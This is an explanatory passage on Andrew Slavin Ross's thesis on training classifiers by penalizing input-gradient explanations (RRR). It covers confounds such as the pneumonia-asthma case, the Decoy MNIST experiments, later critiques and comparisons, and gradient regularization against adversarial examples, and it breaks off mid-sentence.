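# Andrew Slavin Ross's thesis "Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations"

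## The problem, the argument and the training penalty

*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) is Andrew Slavin Ross's Master of Engineering thesis at Harvard University, advised by the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez. It concerns classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, and mostly neural networks, which are classifiers with so many numerical weights that nobody can tell from them what rule the network follows. By 2018 researchers had built tools that explain a network's individual predictions, for instance by highlighting the pixels that mattered most. These tools can show that a network has learned a bad rule, but they don't correct it. Ross therefore trains models with a method he calls explanation regularization, which penalizes wrong predictions as well as explanations that conflict with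 expert knowledge or are needlessly complex.

Much of the thesis had already appeared in print. Chapter 2, which introduces the penalty, largely reproduces a 2017 conference paper by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, *Right for the Right Reasons*. Chapter 3 largely reproduces a 2018 paper by Ross and Doshi-Velez, which applies the penalty to every input feature as a defence against adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. Chapter 4 surveys other kinds of explanation that training could regularize. Ross continued this work in a doctoral dissertation, *Right for the Right Reasons* (2021), and others still pursue it. *AIM* (2025) uses the name "model guidance" for methods that make vision systems right for the right reasons, and *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) steers image models with the same kind of explanation that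 Ross used.

### Why labels can leave a task ambiguous

The most important example for Ross's argument comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. (Ross's second chapter says the models predicted readmission to hospital, but they predicted death.) One of the systems produced human-readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. But the rule was dangerous as a guide to who needs a hospital bed, because asthmatics who stay at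 home are at much higher risk.

The neural networks were the project's most accurate models, and the researchers assumed the networks had learned the asthma rule too. They knew several ways to fix that fault, such as dropping the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they decided against using the networks because they could not tell what other faults like it the networks had.

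Asthma in this case is a confound, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. Ross also describes a boy who learns from his father's examples that every red car is a sports car, and an army network that was meant to find tanks but learned to tell sunny woods from cloudy ones. He notes that the tank story is apocryphal, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces it to a speculative question at a 1960s conference.

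A model is trained only to agree with the labels, so when two rules fit them equally well, the labels don't determine which one it learns. The standard check, accuracy on examples held back from training, can't distinguish the rules either, because the held-back patients passed through the same hospitals and show the same pattern. Ross therefore calls a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, but right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned generalize well and agree with what experts know about the problem.

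Inductive bias is whatever leads a learning method to select one rule over another when both fit the data equally well. Developers can shape that bias with a weight penalty or the design of the network, or they can gather more data so that fewer rules fit, but a confound can remain even after all of these steps.

A penalty on large weights favours rules that the model can express with small ones. Whether such a rule is right depends on the data, and a confound is often an easy signal to use. A network's architecture can build in an invariance. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same detector at every position in an image, so a shape counts equally wherever it appears. This is useful for images in general, but it doesn't determine whether the answer should depend on the shape or the lighting. More data helps when the new examples break the false pattern, as when the boy has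 seen every car in the world. More records from hospitals that rush asthmatics to intensive care will only confirm the false pattern. Caruana and colleagues add that changing or randomizing patients' care just to obtain cleaner data is usually unethical.

### The annotation mask

Ross adds a way to state the missing knowledge directly. An annotation mask, $A$, is a table of zeros and ones with a row for each training example and a column for each input feature. A one marks a feature that should be irrelevant to the prediction for that example. The table can be mostly zeros, since a row of zeros leaves an example with only its label. In effect, the mask is an inductive bias against particular rules, and an expert can write it down without redesigning the network.

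Ross defends this design against three alternatives. One could give each feature a single importance for the whole dataset, but many features matter only in context. The same pixel may be background in one photograph and part of the animal in the next. One could alter the irrelevant features artificially and train the model to ignore the change, but then somebody has to work out, for each field, how to alter a word or a blood test sensibly. One could also delete the marked features, but Ross objects that human annotations may be imprecise, and deletion removes a feature even where the annotator was wrong. His penalty discourages the model from using a marked feature but still allows it to if the labels give strong enough evidence for that feature.

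### The input gradient and the loss

Ross applies the mask to the model's input gradient, which he uses as the explanation. The input gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes as each input feature changes. For an image, it has one number per pixel, and a large number means that a small change to that pixel would change the prediction a lot. Geometrically, the gradient is a vector perpendicular to the decision boundary, the surface where the model switches from one answer to another.

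Gradients were attractive in large part because they are fast to compute. The best-known alternative, LIME, explains a prediction by perturbing the input many times and fitting a simple model to the results. On images of 784 pixels, Ross measured 1.54 seconds per explanation for LIME and 0.000045 seconds for gradients. He offers the timings only to give a sense of scale, but LIME would hardly be practical for a training procedure that explains every example at every pass. Gradients are also differentiable functions of the network's weights, so ordinary training methods can reduce their size.

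Training minimizes a loss, a single number that is lower for better models. Ross's loss has three terms:

$$L=\underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}}+\lambda_1\underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}+\lambda_2\underbrace{\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{small weights}}$$

Here $n$ indexes examples, $k$ classes, $d$ features and $i$ the model's weights $\theta$. The model's predicted probability of class $k$ for example $n$ is $\hat y_{nk}$, and $y_{nk}$ is one for the correct class and zero for the others.

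The "right answers" term is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. It is near zero when the model gives the correct class a probability near one and grows without limit as that probability falls to zero. The "small weights" term is the ordinary weight penalty. The middle term is new, and later authors usually call it RRR. It adds up the logarithms of all the class probabilities, takes the rate at which that sum changes with each feature, keeps only the features that the mask marks, and squares the result. In the slides for a 2017 talk on the paper, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez interpret the summed logarithms as a "distance from total uncertainty". The term thus penalizes a marked feature's effect on the model's confidence. It is zero if the mask is all zeros, and it penalizes every gradient if the mask is all ones, which is the gradient regularization that Harris Drucker and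 Yann LeCun introduced in 1992.

The constant $\lambda_1$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers normally choose such constants by accuracy on held-out data, but this doesn't work when that data contains the same confound as the training data. Ross recommends raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are roughly equal, and he found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. Far above that level, the penalty outweighs the term for predicting the labels, and the model does no better than guessing.

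### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the thesis. A logistic model, the simplest relative of a neural network, has two input features, a true cue and a decoy. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score $z$, and gives label 1 the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The one training example has label 1 and both features equal to 1, and the mask marks the decoy as irrelevant. A "mixed" model has weight 1 on the true cue and 2 on the decoy, while a "clean" model has weight 3 on the true cue and 0 on the decoy.

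| | Mixed model (1, 2) | Clean model (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Score and probability of label 1 | 3; 0.953 | 3; 0.953 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Squared gradient on the decoy | 3.28 | 0 |
| Sum of squared weights | 5 | 9 |
| Probability of label 1 if the decoy flips to −1 | 0.27 (wrong) | 0.953 (right) |

Both models give the same score, so the label cannot separate them, but the gradient can. With two classes, the summed logarithms are $\log p+\log(1-p)$, and their rate of change with the decoy is $(1-2p)$ times the decoy's weight. This rate is $-0.905\times2=-1.81$ for the mixed model, which gives 3.28 when squared, and zero for the clean model.

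The weight penalty alone favors the wrong model, whose penalty is 5, over the right one, whose penalty is 9. Adding the gradient term reverses this preference when $\lambda_1$ exceeds about 1.2 times $\lambda_2$. In most of his experiments Ross set $\lambda_1$ to 1000 and $\lambda_2$ to 0.0001.

### What the penalty takes for granted

Ross's argument explicitly assumes that if explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, forcing them to agree with domain knowledge should also bring the behaviour into line with it. A faithful explanation shows what the prediction depends on. Ross calls input gradients "necessarily faithful", which is true by definition for very small changes to the input. But a confound may change by a lot, and the gradient may not describe how the prediction responds to a large change.

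The main difficulty, which Ross concedes, is that gradients can shrink to zero far from the decision boundary, where the model is confident, and so miss features that matter. In the mixed model, the gradient of the plain probability with respect to the decoy is only 0.09 at the training example, yet flipping the decoy lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.27. The logarithms in Ross's loss work much better here, giving a gradient of 1.81. Ross reports only that this version performed best in practice, but the larger gradient may explain why. Still, penalizing gradients at the training examples cannot guarantee how a flexible network behaves between them.

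Ross also concedes that gradients are hard to interpret, and masks hard to write, when individual features mean little to a person. Examples are a single pixel or one number in the vector that represents a word. For this reason, he later turns to explanations in terms of concepts.

In the asthma case, marking asthma as irrelevant would push its effect on the prediction towards zero, even though asthma raises the risk. The project's logistic regression had learned the same bad rule, but there the researchers could simply change the sign of the weight. Ross's loss cannot require a positive effect, and he lists signed constraints among the possible extensions. A mask on asthma also doesn't stop a network from picking up the same pattern through a related feature, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, which were both in the patients' records. Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung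 disease, too, appeared to lower the risk.

### Penalizing wrong reasons or rewarding right ones

Ross gives two reasons for penalizing large gradients on irrelevant features rather than encouraging large gradients on relevant ones. In many models, even a relevant feature should have a small gradient far from the decision boundary. Also, nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be, so zero is the only target an annotator can set with confidence.

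Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, object that ruling out wrong reasons does not ensure right ones, because a model prevented from using one false cue can switch to another that nobody has marked. They add that pointing to the right reason is much easier than listing every possible mistake, and that anyone who already knows of a false cue would do better to remove it from the data.

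The central objection is logically correct, and one of Ross's own experiments supports it. He made tiny coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the four corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. When he masked only the corners, accuracy was lower than with ordinary training until the training set was fairly large. The penalty discouraged the network from using the easier rule but didn't help it learn the harder one. But a mask can also guide the network to the right rule by marking every pixel that rule doesn't use. When every pixel except the corners was masked, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, while ordinary training needed almost 10,000. So the penalty can do more than rule out known mistakes if the annotator can say where the right evidence is.

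Researchers disagree about whether right or wrong reasons are easier to identify. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022), think wrong reasons are easier, and they point out that rewarding a right reason doesn't necessarily stop a model from using a confound. They compared six correction methods on images with planted false cues. On pictures of clothing, a method that rewards attention to the right region scored 58.2%, no better than the uncorrected model's 58.3%, while RRR reached 89.4%. The reward method did work on a similar set of handwritten digits.

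Removing known false cues makes sense when it is easy to do. Ross would reply, as he does when arguing against deletion, that the annotations may be imprecise. Cutting a region out of a photograph also leaves a hole to fill.

Tao and Shokri also doubt that adding an explanation term to the loss works. They argue that many explanation methods don't reliably show what a model uses, and that the explanation and label terms can pull the weights in opposite directions until training stalls. Their method instead alternates between two steps. The first trains the whole network on the labels. The second feeds the network a copy of the image with everything hidden except the region that explains the label, and adjusts one inserted layer so that the features from the full image resemble those from the copy.

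They averaged accuracy over 30 trained models per setting, using small training sets. With 100 simple drawings of foxes and cats, training on labels alone gave 62.1% accuracy, a gradient penalty that they attribute to Ross's 2017 paper gave 60.1%, and their own method gave 79.9%. With 60 photographs of two nearly identical bird species, the same three methods gave 68.4%, 74.9% and 86.0%. Their method was the most accurate on both tasks, while the gradient penalty helped only on the birds.

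This is weaker evidence against RRR than it looks, because the baseline, as Tao and Shokri describe it, measures the distance between the model's gradients and a map of the relevant region. It therefore penalizes relevant gradients that differ from a set size, the option Ross rejected. Tao and Shokri also cite Friedrich and colleagues as having shown that such methods often fail to beat ordinary training. That finding fits the results on a set of skin-lesion images but not RRR's results on the planted cues.

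Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their own method also cannot make a model use only the right reasons, which they attribute to its use of a loss instead of a hard constraint. RRR has the same weakness, which Ross accepted deliberately so that the method could tolerate an annotator's mistakes.

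## Experiments with planted false cues

Ross's main evidence comes from datasets in which he knew the right explanation in advance. In two of them, he planted a cue that predicts the label in the training data, then removed or scrambled it in the test data. A model that relies on the cue loses accuracy there. Because Ross knows which features carry the cue, he can also check whether an explanation identifies them.

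At the end of the thesis, Ross argues that any test of an explanation method needs this kind of ground truth, an independent way to know what the explanation should be. He cites critics who found that some popular methods didn't help people notice when a model would generalize badly. Other methods gave different explanations after meaningless changes to a model, or the same explanations after drastic ones. Without ground truth, he warns, "we may end up rationalizing our predictions rather than explaining them".

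### Three datasets with known answers

The Toy Color dataset consists of the coloured images from the previous section. Each image is five pixels by five, and each pixel is one of four colours. In one class, the four corners match and the middle three pixels of the top row all differ. In the other class, neither is true. Either rule is enough to classify the images, so this dataset tests only whether the penalty can control which one a network learns.

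With labels alone, the network learned the corner rule from every random starting point. When Ross masked the corners, it switched to the top-row rule. He confirmed this on 1,000 test images, where the largest gradients moved from the corners to the top row as he strengthened the penalty or annotated more examples. Over a wide range of intermediate settings, the network used both rules. The switch took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough when he included annotated images in every batch (the small group of examples the network processes before each weight update).

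With small training sets, masking only the corners lowered accuracy, but masking everything except the three top-row pixels raised it. Ross suggests that the top-row rule may be harder to learn. With four colours, the corners can match in 4 ways, while the three top-row pixels can all differ in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways.

For the second dataset, Iris-Cancer, Ross joined two classic collections of measurements, one of iris flowers and one of breast tumours. Each of the 100 examples combines 4 flower measurements with 30 tumour measurements, and each diagnosis always appears with its own iris species. The network averaged 92% test accuracy over 350 random splits of the data, but only 81% when Ross removed the flower measurements from the test examples. After he masked those measurements in training, accuracy was nearly identical with and without them.

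The ground truth in Iris-Cancer can also reveal a bad explanation. The drop in accuracy shows that the unpenalized network uses the flower measurements. Input gradients identified these measurements, but LIME found only one important feature, a tumour measurement.

Later researchers have used the third dataset, Decoy MNIST, the most. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, on which Ross's network reached 96% test accuracy. He added a four-by-four-pixel gray square to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's brightness is $255-25y$ for the digit $y$, so a zero has a white square and a nine has a nearly black one. In the test images, the brightness is random. The network scored 99.6% in training but 55% in testing, and masking the squares restored its test accuracy to about 96%.

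The network's reliance on the squares is unsurprising. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, reports that models tend to use a false cue when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the real evidence. Handwritten sevens vary, but every seven in the training set has a square of exactly the same shade.

These results are good evidence that the penalty can change what a network uses, since accuracy recovers when the cue no longer works. But the experiments were a favourable test, because Ross could mark every false cue exactly, and in both confounded datasets the cue occupies different features from the real evidence.

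Decoy MNIST also shows why developers cannot use accuracy on held-back training data to choose the penalty strength $\lambda_1$. The held-back images have the same informative squares, so a developer who relies on that accuracy will choose a penalty too weak to matter. Ross instead chooses $\lambda_1$ so that the two loss terms are similar in size. This rule needs no clean data, and in his experiments the highest test accuracy fell within the range it gives.

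### Finding another explanation

Sometimes nobody knows what to mask. For these cases Ross proposes find-another-explanation, which builds the mask from the models' own explanations:

1. Train a model with an empty mask.
2. Compute its input gradients on the training data, and mark the features whose gradients are at least a fraction $c$ of the largest. Ross often set $c$ to 0.67, which marked 2–5% of them.
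3. Train a new model with this mask, so that it has to find other evidence.
4. Add the new model's largest gradients to the mask and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

An expert then inspects the models and picks the one with the best reasons for its predictions. Examples where the models' predictions differ are also good candidates for review or further labelling.

On Toy Color, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy explanations and low accuracy, as expected with only two rules to find. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already recovered the baseline accuracy, but by the last round the models were in some cases using the squares again. On Iris-Cancer, the first model relied heavily on the Iris features, and later models had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy.

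The procedure thus overcame two confounds that nobody had annotated. It does not identify which model is right, however, and on Iris-Cancer anyone choosing by training accuracy would have kept the wrong one. Ross also tried the procedure on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, where he had not planted a false cue. The most important words changed from model to model, and test accuracy was unstable. Choosing among these models would depend entirely on an expert's judgment of which words are good evidence.

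The procedure can also fail on very simple data. In one case, two features were both positive for every example in one class and both negative for every example in the other, so either feature alone was enough to classify perfectly. But Ross's first network learned a diagonal boundary that depends on both, so step 2 marked both features everywhere and left the second model no unmarked feature to use.

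His solution is to train several models at once and penalize them for having similar gradients. With $g_a$ for the input gradient of model $a$, and $\mathcal L_a$ for its ordinary loss, the total loss is

$$\sum_a \mathcal L_a+\sum_{a<b}\frac{(g_a\cdot g_b)^2}{\|g_a\|^2\,\|g_b\|^2+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each fraction is the squared cosine of the angle between two gradients. It is close to 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles. On the two-feature problem, this gave one model with a horizontal boundary and one with a vertical boundary.

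The reason is simple, at least for straight boundaries. To separate the classes completely, a model's score for the positive class must never fall when either feature rises, so neither component of its gradient can be negative. Two such gradients can be at right angles only if each model uses a single feature that the other ignores.

Ross suggests that the number of distinct models the original procedure finds is a rough measure of a dataset's redundancy. In the two-feature problem, the procedure finds only one model where two are possible. He leaves open how to measure the freedom a dataset gives its classifiers. Ross and others developed the simultaneous version further in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019), which appeared at a conference in 2020.

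### Cues that share pixels with the evidence

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) compared RRR with their own method, CDEP, in *Interpretations are Useful*. Like RRR, CDEP adds an explanation term to the loss, but it replaces the gradient with a layer-by-layer estimate of how much a chosen group of features contributes to the output. On Decoy MNIST, RRR raised accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0%, slightly above CDEP's 97.2%.

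They then made colour the false cue by giving each digit its own colour in training and inverting the colours for the test. An ordinary network scored 0.2%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the colours now matched the wrong digits. RRR also scored 0.2%. CDEP reached 31.0% by penalizing the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour, but not those of groups of pixels, which can carry shape.

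RRR fails here because a mask can only mark places in the input, and the colour is in the same places as the digit. An annotator who marks the digit's pixels to discourage the network from using colour also discourages it from using shape. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that converting the images to gray would solve this particular problem, but they chose the problem because it makes reliance on colour easy to measure.

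Their other main test used a real confound in about 21,700 images of skin lesions. Roughly half of the benign images contain a colourful patch, and none of the cancerous ones do. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random cancerous image above a random benign one, so guessing would score 0.5. On test images without patches, RRR lowered AUC from 0.87 to 0.75, while CDEP raised it to 0.89. On the full test set, RRR lowered it from 0.93 to 0.86.

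Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalizing gradients makes it harder for a model to learn relevant features. The skin-cancer result is weak support for that, because they could not tune RRR properly. Training on a gradient penalty requires the gradient of a gradient, which more than doubles the memory needed, so they had to use batches of only 16 images and a very low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings. The memory requirement is a disadvantage of RRR, but it doesn't show how well RRR works on adequate hardware. CDEP's advantage was also small. Dropping the training images with patches gave an AUC of 0.88, which supports Tao and Shokri's advice to remove a known false cue when that is easy.

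### Gradients between the training points

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) examines a more basic weakness, which is that RRR leaves a model free to vary between its training examples. For instance, the function $(1-\cos 2\pi x)/2$ has zero slope at $x=0$ and $x=1$, yet it rises from 0 at those points to 1 halfway between them.

They prove a version of this for Gaussian processes, a family of smooth random functions. Even if the gradient with respect to the cue is zero at every training point, changing the cue by $\delta$ can change the output. Their lower bound on the change is proportional to $\delta$ and to the expected value of $1/\ell^2$, where $\ell$ is roughly the distance over which the function varies. The bound is therefore small only when the functions are very smooth. In a two-dimensional example with a neural network, the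 RRR boundary did not depend on the cue near the training points but curved between them. A strong penalty on the weights straightened the boundary, but such a penalty also smooths the model's response to useful features.

Heo and colleagues prefer robust training, which alters the masked features and trains the model to keep giving the right label. One version searches for the most harmful alteration, and another computes a guaranteed limit on the harm any alteration can do.

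The thesis compares the methods on a harder decoy task in which the false cue fills half the image and can appear on either side of the digit. Ordinary training scored 15.1%, RRR 72.5% and the two kinds of robust training about 68%. Combining RRR with either kind of robust training gave 96.9%. The gradients suggest that each method makes up for the other's weakness. RRR almost eliminated the response to the decoy but also weakened the response to the digit. Robust training preserved the response to the digit but left some response to the decoy, probably because there are too many ways to alter half an image for training to cover them all.

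On the skin images, their results for RRR were less negative than those of Rieger and colleagues. Average accuracy over three groups of images fell only from 77.3% to 76.4%, and accuracy on the worst group rose from 55.9% to 60.2%. That gain is uncertain because RRR's worst-group accuracy varied by several points over only three runs. More importantly, RRR improved accuracy on benign images without patches from 55.9% to 67.1% but reduced it on cancerous ones from 79.6% to 63.2%, which would be a poor trade-off in a clinic. Adding robust training raised the average to 79.6% and the worst group to 67.5%.

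The two skin-cancer studies are hard to compare directly because Heo and colleagues used a small network trained from scratch and measured accuracy by group, while Rieger and colleagues used a large pretrained network and measured AUC. In Heo and colleagues' later study, CDEP's average accuracy was 73.4%, lower than RRR's, so the ranking of the two methods seems to depend on the set-up.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address the gap between training points without giving up the gradient. They replace Ross's penalty at each example $x_n$ with

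$$\max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon}\big\|A_n\odot\nabla_x f(x_n+A_n\odot\xi)\big\|$$

Here $A_n$ is the example's row of the mask, $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature, and $\xi$ is a change smaller than $\epsilon$ to the masked features. The penalty therefore applies to the largest masked gradient in a region around the example. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for complex networks, so they approximate it with random sampling, a guided search or an upper bound. Across tests that include Decoy MNIST, they report about 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods, and masks on only a fifth of the training examples could be enough.

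### Better explanations without better generalization

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) used chest X-rays to test Ross's assumption that better explanations lead to better behaviour. One task was to detect enlarged hearts, and 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one of two image collections. The other was to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients in the training data had been X-rayed from the same direction. The test data reversed both patterns.

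They measured generalization by AUC and the quality of explanations by the overlap between the most important pixels and the region an expert would use, which is 1 when the two match exactly. They tested RRR, GradMask (a similar gradient penalty), and their own method, ActDiff, which shuffles the pixels outside the region and trains the network to process the shuffled and original images in the same way.

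| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

On the heart task, GradMask and ActDiff improved both overlap and AUC. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 without improving overlap, while GradMask had the highest overlap but predicted no better than chance. Overlap and AUC rose together on a synthetic task with a planted box, but Viviano and colleagues found no such correlation in the medical images. They now doubt that maps of important pixels can show whether a model will generalize.

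RRR's results are weaker evidence on that question, because RRR barely changed the explanations. The penalty may have been too weak. Viviano and colleagues tried strengths only up to 10, whereas Ross usually used 1,000, although the two scales may not be directly comparable.

The X-rays also lack the ground truth that Ross asks for. For the heart task, the expert region was just a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the differences between collections were hypothesized to lie. In the pneumonia task, the direction of the X-ray changes how the lungs themselves look. So a network can find a false cue inside the expert region, and Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that none of these methods is sure to prevent this.

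In a recent benchmark, *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) also found that explanations improved more than accuracy. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted a coloured square, a matching type of background or a tint over the whole image as the cue. They tested a gradient penalty much like RRR and a method that rewards explanations for matching the outline of the clothing. These methods increased the share of importance falling on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the cue no longer predicted the class.

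Methods that alter the training images did better, with average gains of up to 4.8 points. The most effective one also trains the network on copies of the images that show only the clothing. It worked best on squares and backgrounds, which are easy to remove, and less well on the tint, which remains on the clothing. Altering these images is simple and evidently worthwhile, though Ross had decided against altering inputs.

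Someone with only confounded data may not get even the 1.6-point gain. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on test images in which the cue was random, and a hospital whose records all contain the same false pattern has no such images.

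## Tests with adversarial attacks and human judges

In the planted-cue experiments, Ross changed one feature of the data between training and testing. His third chapter goes further and lets an attacker choose the test conditions. The attacker uses adversarial examples, which can look unchanged to a person when they are images. Examples made to fool one network often fool others trained on the same data, so the attacker doesn't need access to the target network.

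An expert can't write a useful annotation mask against adversarial attacks, because the attacker may alter any pixel. Ross therefore penalizes the input gradient on all of them. He hypothesizes that a network whose input gradients are smoother and have fewer extreme values will be easier to interpret and harder to fool, since users can use the gradient to see which pixels affect the prediction and attackers can use it to choose which pixels to change.

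The gradients of ordinary image networks look like noise, and researchers had developed ways to smooth them into clearer pictures. Ross objects that this smoothing may hide a real sensitivity to background pixels, and he would rather train a network whose raw gradients are already smooth. He and Doshi-Velez first reported the resulting experiments in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the preprint of their 2018 conference paper.

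### Shrinking gradients and hiding them

Training minimizes the cross-entropy $H$ plus a penalty:

$$H+\lambda\sum_d\Big(\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_d}\Big)^2$$

The sum over the input features $x_d$ is the squared length of the loss's input gradient, $\nabla_x H$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and LeCun used this method to improve generalization. They called it double backpropagation because training computes a gradient with respect to the input, then differentiates that gradient with respect to the weights. The method's use as a defence relies on a small change $v$ to the input changing the loss by about $v\cdot\nabla_x H$. If the gradient is small, the attacker needs a larger change to cause a wrong answer.

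But a network can have tiny gradients and still be easy to fool. Ross's example is defensive distillation, which trains a network with its scores divided by a constant (50 in his experiments) and then uses it without the division. For illustration, if a two-class network has a scaled score of 3 in training, its score in use is 150. The gradient of the loss then falls from a moderate value to less than $10^{-60}$, which a computer normally rounds to zero. An attack that follows the gradient no longer has a direction to follow, even though the decision boundary has not moved.

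In gradient masking, a network's gradients become useless to an attacker, but the network is still easy to fool. Ross could detect this by attacking each network with adversarial examples made for the others. On two of his three datasets, attacks on the distilled network usually left the image unchanged, while examples made for other networks fooled it easily. Gradient regularization should leave gradients that are small but informative, so following them eventually changes the image in a way that fools every network.

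### Results against attacks

Ross trained small convolutional networks on three sets of images: MNIST, SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). His simplest attack changes every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. A targeted version changes the pixels to make a chosen wrong label more likely, and an attacker can repeat either one in small steps. Another attack searches for the few pixels that most increase the probability of the wrong label. He compared gradient regularization with distillation and with adversarial training, which in his tests added examples from the one-step attack to the training data.

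Gradient regularization did slightly better overall than adversarial training against adversarial examples transferred from undefended networks. Adversarial training was sometimes better against changes no larger than those used in its training, and gradient regularization was generally better against larger ones. When the attacker had access to the defended network itself, gradient regularization still helped, but less than adversarial training. The two defences failed on different examples, and a network trained with both was the most robust on SVHN.

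Examples made to fool a gradient-regularized network also fooled all the others, including the network with both defences. This supports Ross's view that the penalty makes gradients more informative. It also weakens his result on transferred examples because, as Ross points out, an attacker can train their own regularized network and use it to make the attack.

### The human pilot

Repeated attacks on the regularized networks often produced images that looked like the wrong label. Calling an altered 0 a 6 is hardly a mistake if it looks like a 6, so Ross ran a pilot study in which 11 people each judged 30 altered digits. They weren't told the original label, and they listed the two labels a reasonable classifier would most plausibly give, or none if nothing seemed plausible. Ross counted a network's mistake as reasonable if the person listed the attacker's target or found the image unrecognizable.

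| Share of images | Normal network | Distilled network | Gradient-regularized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: taken for target | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN: taken for target | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

The regularized network has the highest figure in every row, and in written comments people called many of its MNIST examples convincing. But the evidence is weak. The difference in unreasonable mistakes between the regularized and normal networks had a p-value of 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The definition of a reasonable mistake also favours a network that is hard to fool, because the attack has to change its images more. This may make them unrecognizable, and Ross counts mistakes on unrecognizable images as reasonable. The share of images that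 people took for the target avoids this problem, but on SVHN it was only 6.3 points higher than for the normal network.

The judges saw no examples from adversarially trained networks. Ross nevertheless concludes in the chapter's summary that repeated attacks produce images that legitimately resemble their targets when the network was trained with gradient regularization, but not when it was adversarially trained. That conclusion can only be based on Ross's inspection of the images. He acknowledges that a proper test would need a larger study that includes adversarial training.

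### L1 and curvature penalties

Ross also tried penalizing the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of its absolute values. If an attack can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, it can increase the loss by at most about $\epsilon\|\nabla_x H\|_1$, which the L1 penalty directly penalizes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, networks with the L1 penalty tended to resist the one-step attack better than those with the squared penalty, and their adversarial examples transferred less to other networks.

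On CIFAR-10, Ross found that an L1 penalty did not make the gradients significantly sparser than the squared penalty did. An L1 penalty usually drives many values to zero, which would give an explanation that highlights only a few pixels. He suggests that sparsity may be neither achievable nor desirable for complex images.

Adversarial training, however, does give sparser gradients, and Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They study networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training that limits the change to each pixel. They prove that, as the data and the network grow and the attack shrinks at suitable rates, training selects from the most accurate classifiers one that minimizes the average L1 norm of the gradient plus a measure of complexity. So adversarial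 training acts in part as an implicit L1 gradient penalty. In experiments, they found the same sparsity in much deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, though the proof doesn't cover those networks.

Another option is to penalize curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes, which is described by a table of second derivatives called the Hessian. On a problem with two input features, Ross found that a Hessian penalty gave flatter and wider decision boundaries than a gradient penalty. It also behaved better at very high strengths, where the gradient penalty drove the gradient to zero in places near the edge of the data. However, the Hessian penalty takes more computation as the number of input features grows, and an ImageNet picture has over 150,000. Ross points to estimates that need less computation, which compare the gradient at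 an input with the gradient at a slightly noisy copy.

### Stronger attacks and larger images

Ross's comparison was easy on gradient regularization in one respect, because he trained the rival defence on one-step attacks. Multi-step adversarial training, which follows the gradient repeatedly to find each example, soon became the standard. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, compared gradient regularization with this stronger method. They also proved that no change smaller than $\varepsilon$ can cause an error on an input $x$ if

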